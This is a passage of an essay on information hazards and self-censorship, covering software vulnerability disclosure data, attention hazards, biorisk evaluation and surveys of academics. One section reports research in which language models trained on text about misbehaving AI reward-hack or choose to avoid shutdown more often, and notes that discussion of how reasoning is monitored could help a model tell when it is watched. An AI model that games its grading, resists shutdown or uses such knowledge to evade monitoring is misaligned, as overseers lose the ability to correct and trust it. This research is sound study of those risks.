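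AI may shorten T for everyone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can search large amounts of code for flaws, work that used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Once attackers have similar models, keeping quiet about a flaw will protect users for less time.

Publishing a dangerous idea does less harm if somebody else would soon publish it anyway, but any harm done in the months before they would have published still counts. People often defend publication by predicting that somebody else will publish soon, and they may be wrong. A speaker cannot withdraw what she has published, so waiting has some value if she expects to learn more. Waiting can also do harm, since a design flaw is much easier to correct before millions of people have adopted the design.

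### A documented attention hazard

Information can be public for decades and still be new to the person who would misuse it. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that although biological and chemical weapons were extremely dangerous, his group had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. Alan Cullison, an American reporter, found the letter on an al-Qaeda computer he obtained in Kabul in 2001 and later published it in *The Atlantic*.

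This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because a potential misuser describes how he became interested. In 1999, anyone could read about biological weapons in history books. A speaker who assumed that T was zero because the subject was public would have been wrong about this listener. Zawahiri also mentions a particular part of the message, that the weapons were easy to make. Officials could have argued for better defences without repeating that.

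The letter doesn't show how much harm the warnings did. Zawahiri may have been wrong about what had influenced him, and his group might have found the idea elsewhere. Al-Qaeda is not known to have carried out a biological attack. The warnings presumably also persuaded governments to prepare. The letter is good evidence that attention hazards exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often public warnings lead someone to attempt an attack, and nobody records the warnings that attackers ignored.

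### What happens when people disclose software flaws

Software security has much better data because researchers can count both disclosures and attacks. People in the field have long disagreed about whether someone who finds a flaw should publish it immediately or tell the software's maker first.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on flaws that were secret, flaws that were public but unrepaired, and flaws that were public and repaired. On average, the repaired flaws attracted the most attacks. After allowing for the passage of time, they found that repairing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while repairing a secret one caused a spike that gradually declined. Even a purely defensive announcement can therefore do harm, probably because attackers learn of the flaw from the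 repair, which many users are slow to install.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms to compare security flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms. The effect was larger in periods with many reported flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both methods.

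In a summary for the *LSE Business Review*, Mitra and Ransbotham add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that full disclosure made defenders act faster, and don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their findings suggest that publication mainly makes attacks happen sooner, which is how the formula treats it. But the same number of attacks may do more damage if they reach more firms before those firms have protected themselves than if they are repeated attempts on a few. Mitra and Ransbotham also point out that poorer or less sophisticated people may bear more of the harm.

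Some attackers know about a flaw before anyone discloses it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. So even when a few attackers already know about a flaw, most may not, and disclosing it to them can greatly increase the harm.

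Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the average time to exploit a flaw at about minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, about a week before the maker released a repair. This average can include only flaws that somebody attacked, and most flaws are never attacked. In Mosk's data on flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers had exploited between 1.4% and 2.4% by late October 2026, depending on the group of firms that made the software. A person who estimates p for an ordinary flaw could start from these rates and adjust them for how attractive the target is.

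Mosk also studied Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Independent researchers and firms in China and Russia could not get access. Compared with Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before.

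Mosk found no sign that the number of exploited flaws rose with the number of disclosures. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share exploited within one month fell by about 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms. Other people published working demonstrations of the flaws roughly in proportion to the number of disclosures, at least compared with other large non-Chinese firms, but attacks did not increase with them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, a disclosure adds less risk when many other flaws are already public.

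These results have limits. Exploitation is so rare that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. Anthropic chose the firms, and attacks on Chinese products tend to come to light later. The number of flaws already under attack when the firms disclosed them did not fall, so the data do not show that the firms were the first to find flaws that attackers would have used. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them, so repairing flaws may be harder than finding them.

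Even the dates in this field are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated repair for only 15.7% of them. Most of the exploitation dates were actually the days a catalogue listed the flaw, and over a thousand fell on days when a catalogue added a large batch. In their first attempt, 40% of the dates marked when a demonstration was published, not when an attack occurred. Estimates of T based on such records may be wrong by years.

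The findings may also not apply outside software. A software maker can often send users a fix within days, so defenders can gain a lot from early disclosure. A weakness in how hospitals detect disease, or a pathogen that no vaccine stops, may have no comparable fix. In those fields B may be smaller and the danger may last much longer, so a rule that works for software could be too permissive.

### Fears about how the public will react

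The feared harm often comes from ordinary people who might draw an ugly conclusion from a finding. In 2023, Cory Clark, Maja Graso, Ilana Redstone and Philip Tetlock tested how well people predict such reactions. *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, describes their two experiments.

In one study, 983 people read excerpts from studies with potentially controversial findings, for example that female protégés benefit more from male than from female mentors, or that children with same-sex parents are no worse off than others. A third of the participants said which of ten responses they would support, such as paying for more research or discouraging young women from approaching female mentors. The rest estimated what percentage of American adults would support each response. They overestimated support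 for harmful responses and underestimated support for helpful ones. The more people overestimated the harms, the more they tended to favour censoring research.

Participants in the first group might have hidden their less respectable views. In the other experiment, with 882 people, the researchers therefore promised to donate $100 to each cause that a majority supported, and offered $100 gift cards to the five people with the most accurate estimates. The results were much the same. Participants correctly predicted that helpful responses would be more popular than harmful ones, but they misjudged the size of the difference.

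These experiments are a reason to lower an intuitive estimate of harm when the worry is about public opinion. They bear on Kitcher's argument about research into group differences, which relies partly on predicting how the public will react. They are also relevant to the man at the institute if he fears donors would overreact to a frank discussion. He could ask a few donors how they would respond to an unsuccessful programme in general, and might find them calmer than he expects.

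These experiments provide little evidence about rare and determined attackers. If one person in ten million would use a recipe for a weapon, the average person's good sense gives no protection, and a survey of 983 people would almost certainly not include him. The experiments also measured support for responses, not what people went on to do, and the participants were members of the public rather than experts in the danger concerned. A biosecurity specialist should not lower her estimate of the risk of an attack because laypeople misjudged reactions to a study of mentoring.

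### Text about misaligned AI as training data

In AI safety, the potential misuser of an idea can also be an AI system. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from the internet. This text includes essays and stories in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. If a model learns from these examples how AI systems usually behave, discussing the danger might help bring it about. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

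*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports a direct test of this harm at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, instead of doing what the user wanted. The researchers trained models on artificial documents that discussed whether Claude, the company's AI, does this, but contained no examples of it. In one of their most capable models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% when the documents said that Claude often cheats, and fell to 3.5% when they said that it never does.

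They then gave a model more realistic further training, the kind developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. This almost entirely removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests, although some weaker effects remained. They also warn that they used an unrealistically large volume of text.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* drew on this work to argue that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make AI systems more likely to act that way.

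Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), varying only the material about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios and asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one that might be tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios resembled the artificial documents used in training, and the others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

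| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like the added documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models better behaved, which supports the worry. But the filter also removed fiction about evil machines, such as HAL 9000, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing safety research. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so a model can apparently read about harmful actions without imitating them.

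After the researchers trained all four models to act as assistants, the one trained on extra stories about misbehaving AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But when they added the stories only near the end of initial training, some of the harm lasted. They used small models and multiple-choice questions, and did not try the more elaborate methods that leading companies use.

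*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The documents had the expected effects on questions similar to the ones they described, but these effects tended to disappear in realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted by itself. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad AI did better than the one that had read about good AI. OpenAI gave the models no safety training and calls the results preliminary.

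Text can still matter when developers choose it for a purpose. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on documents discussing their intended values changed what the models learned from later training, so two models with identical later training could end up with different values.

Someone deciding whether to publish an essay needs to estimate how much harm one more essay would add. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens of stories and articles about bad AI, roughly as much as 750,000 essays of 5,000 words each. This raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on familiar scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. Hu and colleagues got most of the effect with the equivalent of about 9,000 such essays, but they gave the text to the model in concentrated form. A single essay on the open internet therefore probably has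 a very small effect, though an unusually popular one might inspire thousands of imitations.

Developers can also reduce the harm by leaving documents out of the training data or adding better ones. A general ban on discussing misaligned AI would make the problem harder to understand, and these experiments provide little evidence that it would help. The case for restraint is stronger when a text contains details that a badly behaved model could use. Tice and colleagues mention detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, which might help the model work out when someone is watching. They suggest filtering such material out of the training data, which would still let researchers discuss it among themselves.

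### Why evidence on biological risk is scarce

Estimates are hardest to check when the possible loss is largest. To find out whether an AI system or a published idea would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers would ideally compare people who have access to it with people who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends experiments of this kind. One group works with ordinary resources such as a search engine, a second group also has the AI system, and the system attempts the task alone. The first group's results directly measure counterfactual availability, which is what people could do without the new help.

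Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. The ratio is easy to understand, but the harm estimate needs the difference between the two. Help that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% has a ratio of five and adds 0.4 percentage points. Help that raises it from 10% to 50% has the same ratio but adds 40 points. If nobody could do the task before, the ratio is infinite however small the new chance of success is. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign that calls for the closest scrutiny, which is reasonable, but it can't be used in the formula as it stands.

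Nobody can run the most informative version of this experiment, because it would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, it might also break the law, so researchers substitute harmless tasks. Someone who can grow safe bacteria may be unable to do any of the harder steps, while someone who fails at the harmless task may find another route to the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether success on one predicts success on another. These checks can cover only tasks that people are allowed to perform, so researchers still have to guess how well the results apply to the dangerous task.

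Secrecy widens the gap. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, companies often test their models for dangerous abilities in private and publish only brief summaries, which rarely compare the model with existing tools. Studies that measure how much help a model adds beyond those tools tend to have too few participants or lack proper control groups. Biosecurity specialists also disagree about how much danger AI adds, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement because some of the relevant evidence would itself be an information hazard.

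Decisions can't always wait for better studies. In 2025, several companies released new AI models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That result is compatible with a large danger or almost none. But when the possible loss is so large, wide uncertainty is itself a reason for caution, as in the worked example. The companies chose a middle course, like the researcher who tells only defenders.

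Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register of planned experiments, where independent reviewers could check the methods without making them public. An individual can do something similar by telling a colleague what kind of attacker she has in mind, how many years she thinks silence would gain, and what range of probabilities she used, without revealing the idea. If several people know the same idea, comparing their estimates also makes it less likely that the most optimistic of them will publish alone.

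## What surveys of self-censorship show

In surveys and interviews, many academics report withholding views on controversial subjects, often because they fear retaliation from colleagues, activists or the public. Some also fear harm to others. Silence therefore doesn't always mean that someone has estimated the harm an idea could do. There is good evidence about American psychology professors, but much less about AI researchers.

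### Psychology professors and ten taboo conclusions

In early 2021, Clark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars with doctorates in psychology or related fields to find out which conclusions were taboo. Most answers involved genetic, evolutionary or other biological explanations for differences between groups, especially where women do worse than men or Black people do worse than white people. The researchers chose ten conclusions for variety as well as popularity. Late that year they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take a survey, and 470 answered at least some of it.

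The professors rated each conclusion from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They also rated, from 0 to 100, how reluctant they would be to share their view of it in a professional setting, and how strongly they thought scholars should be discouraged from testing it. The table gives the average ratings.

| Conclusion | Belief that it is true | Reluctance to share one's view | Wish to discourage research |
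|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion evolved because it gave some men an evolutionary advantage | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Racial bias is not the main cause of higher crime rates among Black Americans | 47 | 44 | 7 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
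| Genes explain 10% or more of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason there are few women in science and engineering | 45 | 38 | 9 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 | 6 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 | 9 |
| Demographic diversity at work often leads to worse performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

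For every conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. They may not all have known the evidence. Young (2024) points out in *Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science* that nobody can tell how well informed they were on each subject.

Reluctance also ranged from 0 to 100 and was moderate on average. The professors had little wish to discourage research, even on genes and intelligence, where they disagreed most about whether to discourage it. The figures in the last column are average ratings, not percentages of professors. An average of 23 could mean that about a quarter wanted the strongest possible discouragement and the rest wanted none, or that everyone wanted a little.

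The professors also rated the risk of various punishments if they shared their views on these subjects openly. Later they rated how much they would support punishing a scholar who proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for sex or race differences in success. They expected much more punishment than they supported.

| Punishment | Average rating of the risk to oneself | Average support for doing it to such a scholar |
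|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism by peers | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels, such as "bigot" | 53 | 10 |
| Dismissal | 18 | 6 |

Professors may overestimate how many of their colleagues would punish them, or they may be right to fear the few who would. A handful of people can run a social media campaign, even if most of the profession despises them for it. The professors surveyed reported contempt for colleagues who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds.

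Tenure made almost no difference to professors' reluctance, which averaged 40 among the tenured and 41 among the untenured. Clark and colleagues suggest that this may be because tenure doesn't protect anyone from ostracism or insults. It should protect against dismissal, but only about 40% of the professors saw no risk at all of losing their jobs for sharing what they believed.

Most of the professors set a very high bar for suppressing a social science finding because of harm. About 42% would never do it, 34% would want evidence that the harm couldn't be avoided any other way, 18% would want clear evidence of harm, and 7% would accept anything less. By the majority's standard, a researcher who saw a 0.2% yearly chance of a disastrous attack would have to publish. But the professors were thinking about social science, where findings rarely give anyone a new weapon.

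### How silence can distort a consensus

For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who believed the conclusion more strongly were also more reluctant to share their view (correlations of 0.15 to 0.50). The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which professors were more reluctant to discuss if they doubted it (a correlation of −0.56).

If one side of a dispute is quieter, listeners will misjudge how many people agree with each side. Suppose 100 professors are evenly divided over a conclusion, and 30% of those who believe it speak up, compared with 60% of those who don't. The audience hears 15 people in favour and 30 against. If some believers then decide that they are in a small minority, and only 20% of believers speak next time, the audience hears 10 in favour and 30 against. The even split now looks like three to one, although nobody has changed their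 mind or produced new evidence.

This doesn't suggest that the taboo conclusions are true. People can be afraid to state a false belief, and the example works just as well if the quiet half is wrong. Clark and colleagues also asked only how reluctant people felt, not what they had said at real conferences, so nobody knows how large the distortion is. They did find that professors who thought a conclusion was false tended to be somewhat more willing to discourage research on it. If those professors succeed, the people who could correct a mistaken majority will have less evidence, in addition to being more reluctant to speak.

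### What a 10% response rate allows

About nine in ten of the professors who received an invitation didn't answer. This could badly skew a survey of self-censorship, because people who keep quiet at work may also avoid questionnaires. Suppose half of all professors keep some view to themselves. If 5% of those professors respond, compared with 15% of the rest, the overall response rate is 10% and only 25% of respondents are self-censoring. If they are instead more likely to respond, perhaps because they feel aggrieved, and the two rates are swapped, the share is 75%.

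Clark and colleagues compared the respondents with 300 randomly chosen people from the group they had invited. The two groups were similar in age, gender, academic rank and politics, which makes a large distortion less likely. But professors of the same age and politics can differ in their willingness to discuss a taboo, which staff directories don't record. The researchers also warn that some people may have skipped questions or hidden their views despite the promise of anonymity.

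The survey is therefore good evidence that these fears and disagreements exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. The link between belief and reluctance is somewhat more reliable than the averages, because non-response could create a false link only if it depended on both, for example if outspoken believers and reticent doubters were especially unlikely to take part. The results also come from a single discipline in 2021, at leading universities in one country.

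Figures on self-censorship also depend heavily on the question asked. Clark and colleagues' 2023 paper on censorship by scientists cites a national survey in which 25% of American faculty were very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications, while 91% were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings or presentations, or on social media. The larger figure may include professors who sometimes hesitate before posting online.

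### What scientists avoid, and how they explain it

Self-censorship is hard to count, partly because people forget it. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005, *Forbidden Knowledge*) planned to survey how often scientists avoid research that seems off limits. They dropped the plan after ten pilot interviews because few of the scientists could easily recall deciding against a line of research, and the scientists generally had "little insight into what they do not do, and why". Instead, they held longer interviews in 2002 and 2003 with 41 researchers at leading American universities, in fields such as microbiology, neuroscience, sociology, and drug and alcohol research.

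Nearly half of the 41 researchers felt constrained by formal rules, such as government regulations, but they felt more affected by informal ones. Seventeen said that someone had targeted their work for censure. Several had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups. One explained, "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible."

Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) analysed the same interviews more fully in another article called *Forbidden Knowledge*. The constraint researchers mentioned most often was the mere expectation of punishment. One researcher studied cocaine addiction and knew that giving patients vouchers for drug-free urine samples worked very well, but his group avoided research on it because he could imagine the story on the front page of the local paper. No such story had appeared, and he called his worry intuitive. Avoiding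 controversy may have deprived patients of a useful treatment.

Sixteen of the 41 researchers said that they or their colleagues had dropped or withheld research because it conflicted with their discipline's accepted beliefs. Yet about 90% disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clash with society's norms. Many researchers apparently support open inquiry in principle but avoid some research themselves.

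Some of their unspoken rules were about danger. One scientist said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". This rule is as informal as the one against studying dogs, but it protects the public, and a microbiologist could explain how. Counting unspoken rules in a survey would not distinguish between the two.

Other researchers feared both misuse of their findings and trouble for themselves. A neuroscientist said that people who study sexual orientation worry about providing ammunition for groups that treat homosexuality as a disease. A researcher who studied HIV had a similar fear about data on risky sex among gay men. He published the data anyway because he also felt obliged to report what was happening, but his fear led him to explain carefully how he had collected them.

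Researchers can also be wrong about what is forbidden. One microbiologist said that nobody in their right mind would apply for money to study the genetics of race. By the time Kempner and colleagues published their analysis, other scientists were studying that subject.

The interviews show these motives in detail, but the percentages can't be applied to scientists in general, because the researchers chose fields where they expected controversy and fewer than half of the people they approached took part.

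Kempner also surveyed 162 lead researchers in the United States whose federal grants had come under political attack, and 82 replied. Kempner and colleagues report that many felt silenced, while a minority said the attack had strengthened their commitment. Yet even this minority left out what they thought was most controversial in order to get funding. Asking only whether they felt intimidated would have missed their self-censorship.

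### Protective motives

In their 2023 paper, Clark and colleagues argue that scientists who censor themselves or others mainly want to protect their own reputation, a student or colleague who would suffer for raising a subject, or people outside science whom a finding might hurt. A supervisor who tells a student to avoid a topic may be worried about the student's career, her own reputation and the group the research describes, all at the same time.

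Their evidence includes a database kept by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group. It lists 486 scholars targeted for their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023. In 64 cases, other scholars targeted a colleague's research, and nearly all of these cases involved concerns about harm. Concern about harm is not a new motive. In a 1948 survey of psychologists about Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, 17% of the men and 25% of the women wanted it censored, and one respondent feared its influence on "the young, the suggestible, the weak".

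The stated reason for declining to discuss an idea may not be the real one, however. Clark and colleagues describe a study in which university ethics boards were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical proposal about women or minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but didn't apply them consistently. A stated concern about harm could also hide another motive, even though the person who raises it may believe it.

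Sincere concern about harm can also be mistaken. In Social Science Space's interview *A Behavioral Scientist’s Take on the Dangers of Self-Censorship in Science* (2024), Cory Clark says that silence to prevent harm might be praiseworthy, but that nobody knows whether scientists accurately predict the effects of their findings. The public overestimated harmful reactions to research in the experiments, which is one reason for doubt, though nobody has run a comparable test on scientists' predictions.

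The 2023 paper makes an exception for extreme harms that scientists can demonstrate, such as a higher risk of nuclear war or a pandemic. It accepts that it may be reasonable to consider the danger before spreading such work. According to Clark, its 39 authors disagreed, with some thinking that censoring science is probably best for society in a few cases and others that it probably never is.

### Why weighing a taboo question can cause offence

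Judging whether a subject is too dangerous to discuss requires thinking about it, and people may punish someone merely for doing that. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied reactions to breaches of what they call sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing them with something ordinary seems wrong.

In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, he had to choose between spending $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy and on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. He decided either quickly or after long thought. Readers' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 1.5 when he quickly chose to save the boy and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. It averaged 5.7 when he chose the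 other needs after long thought.

Other participants read that the director had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. They were less outraged when he thought for a long time than when he decided quickly. Choosing between two lives is terrible but acceptable, so deliberating showed respect. When the choice was between a life and money, deliberating suggested that he might be willing to trade a life for money.

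Tetlock and colleagues also tested reactions to what they call forbidden base rates. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of houses in a town that suffer fires or break-ins each year. Students judged whether an insurance executive should charge more in towns where 10% of houses suffered such damage than in towns where fewer than 1% did. Some read that most residents of the riskier towns were Black. After reading this, students with liberal views on race objected much more strongly to higher prices. They were no more likely than others to dispute the figures, but they said that using the figures would be wrong even if they were true.

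Another experiment found a similar reaction among Christian fundamentalists. They were outraged by suggestions that ordinary accidents, such as Joseph deciding to leave Mary, could have changed the life of Jesus. They had no special objection to the same kind of reasoning about other people.

In several of the experiments, people who had only considered a forbidden idea became more eager to show loyalty to the value it threatened. For example, liberal participants who learned that the insurance prices they had set would burden Black residents most became more interested in attending a rally for racial equality.

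These cases were imaginary, and most of the experiments used students as participants. But the results suggest why a community might learn little about a taboo subject even if every member is willing to reach the approved conclusion. Suppose a researcher at the institute carefully weighs the evidence on whether its programme has failed and decides that it hasn't. He may still lose some of his colleagues' trust because he didn't dismiss the question at once, so he would be safer if he quickly refused to discuss it.

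Outrage at a question doesn't prove that the fear of harm is unfounded, though. Higher insurance prices would hurt people in the poorer towns, and the students who objected had a moral argument about who should bear the cost.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest relevant survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 took part in September and October 2019. That year OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing fears of malicious use, and researchers were arguing about whether the staged release was responsible.

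Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing a piece of work before releasing it, a practice known as pre-publication review. 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Support was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to prioritize it more.

Among the respondents, 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. This distinction is more useful than one between openness and secrecy, because a general description lets others criticise an idea without giving them a working system.

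But Zhang and colleagues asked what institutions and researchers should do, not what the respondents themselves had withheld or why. A person can support pre-publication review and still say everything she thinks. The response rate was 17%, and 91% of the respondents were men. Researchers in industry were less likely to take part than those in universities, and the survey was done three years before ChatGPT was released.

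In April 2026, the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent group, invited junior staff at AI safety organisations to take a four-minute survey on what they withhold from senior colleagues, why, and how much this matters. The post, *“Prestige Tax”: Quantifying Epistemic Silence in AI Safety Teams*, gives no results. It cites research on ordinary workplaces to argue that silence is common, but people in AI safety may be more or less silent than other employees.

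The survey could find out whether junior researchers are afraid of looking foolish, but its design has two problems. Its invitation describes silence as a serious problem, which will tend to attract people who already think it is one. It also gives only three example reasons for silence: damage to one's reputation, fear of wasting a senior person's time and lack of confidence. This leaves out the fear that someone would misuse the information, which AI safety researchers often give as their reason for keeping quiet.

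Neither survey can tell us how often AI safety researchers stay silent, or how much of their silence is hazard restraint.

### Questions that would separate the two fears

A better survey would ask about a particular occasion, since people find it hard to describe their self-censorship in general terms. Respondents could recall the last work-related view or finding they kept to themselves and, without revealing it, rate separately how much they feared that someone would misuse it and how much they feared for their own position. Asking for only one reason would hide the mixed motives that Kempner and colleagues found.

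People may not know their own motives, so the survey should also include questions about what they would do if one of the dangers disappeared. One question could be whether they would publish a finding anonymously, which would protect them from punishment but still give the finding to anyone who might misuse it. Another could be whether they would tell their manager in a secure meeting, where they could still be punished but the finding would not reach people likely to misuse it.

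| | Would publish it anonymously | Would not publish it anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| **Would tell the manager in a secure meeting** | Probably neither fear | Fear of harm |
| **Would not tell the manager** | Fear of punishment | Both fears, or some other reason |

The security researcher would tell the software's maker about the weakness under her own name, but wouldn't publish it even anonymously. If the man at the institute would criticise the programme in an anonymous post but not in front of its director, he is probably afraid of the director. A colleague might criticise it to the director but refuse to post about it even anonymously, because he wants to protect the institute's funding. He would give the same answers as the security researcher, so the survey would also have to ask who would be harmed, and how.

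Some respondents won't answer honestly even if they are anonymous. Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a list experiment. They give one group four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same list plus "I have kept back a criticism because it could damage my career", and a third gets it plus "I have kept back a finding because someone could misuse it". If the first group averages 1.8 statements and the second 2.1, about 30% of the second group have kept back a criticism for that reason, but nobody can tell which people they are. The method needs large samples, which are hard to get in a field as small as AI safety. With 200 people in each group, the estimate could easily be wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points.

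A list experiment also misses people who ignore the survey. Clark and colleagues suggest handing out unmarked paper questionnaires at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes, which might reach people who distrust or overlook an email. In AI safety, researchers would also need to find people who have left the field, since some may have left because of what they couldn't say.

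## Telling a hazardous question from an uncomfortable one

A colleague can't learn from surveys why a particular person refused to answer a particular question. She has to judge from what he says and does, such as the harm he describes, what he holds back and from whom, what would make him speak, and how he treats people who ask.

Several of these tests adapt rules for official secrets. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the conditions under which American officials may classify information, restricting it to people with permission to see it. The order still applied in August 2026. Its rules govern officials' conduct, so using them to judge a colleague's motives is an inference. But its drafters had to distinguish in writing between dangerous and embarrassing information.

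The tests are about motive and don't settle whether the danger is real. Someone who avoids a subject because it is awkward may accidentally keep a real hazard quiet, and a careful person may be wrong about the risk.

### The harm he describes

One test is whether the person declining can explain, at least to a third person whom both sides trust, how discussing the question could lead to harm. Under the order, an official may classify information only if he can "identify or describe" the damage that disclosure would do, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Similarly, Navaie's proposed code for AI safety research requires anyone who wants to restrict a result to state who could misuse it, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether a partial release would be safe enough, what level of access they propose, and when they will reconsider.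 If any of these is missing, the reviewers have a reason to reject the restriction.

Someone avoiding a taboo often can't describe a path to harm, because he fears the reaction to the question. But an articulate person can invent one, and an expert may sense a danger before he can explain it. The description is better evidence if it includes something the third person can check, such as whether the software's maker has released a patch.

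Another test is who would suffer from disclosure. The order forbids officials from keeping information secret to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Its test is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which counts embarrassment and lost competitive advantage as hazards. People are often tempted to hide such things. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, suggests that organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks unless the law protects them when they disclose it.

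Damage to a reputation can also hurt outsiders. The man at the institute may believe that a frank answer would reach the donors, that they would withdraw, that a careless group would get the money, and that this group would do serious damage. He should be able to defend every step, because if each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 6% chance.

A colleague can also ask whether his objection would weaken if the idea were false. This test is an inference from Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. A recipe that doesn't work is of little use to an attacker, so someone who fears misuse should worry less about it. Someone who finds the subject improper may object either way, like the students who said that using the insurance figures would be wrong even if they were true.

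This test is poor at detecting embarrassment, because the man at the institute would happily discuss the claim that its programme had failed once a review had refuted it. A more revealing test is whether he would let someone investigate the claim before anyone knows if it is true. False ideas can also do harm, for example if a worthless recipe inspires someone to attempt an attack. That harm falls outside the definition, but it may still be a reason for silence.

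### What he holds back, and from whom

A person who fears misuse can often withhold the dangerous detail and discuss everything else. The order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are secret. If the secret part is small, they should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. Participants in the AI risk workshop supported sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. The security researcher can refuse to explain the attack but still discuss how common such weaknesses are and whether the law should make firms repair them, whereas the man at the institute refuses to discuss the subject at all.

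Sometimes the whole idea is dangerous. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible can help others copy it. The order also lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

It also helps to know whether he would discuss the matter with vetted people, for the same reason that the survey question about telling a manager in a secure meeting is useful. This test is an inference from the two motives, though Navaie's code provides for sharing sensitive material with vetted outsiders.

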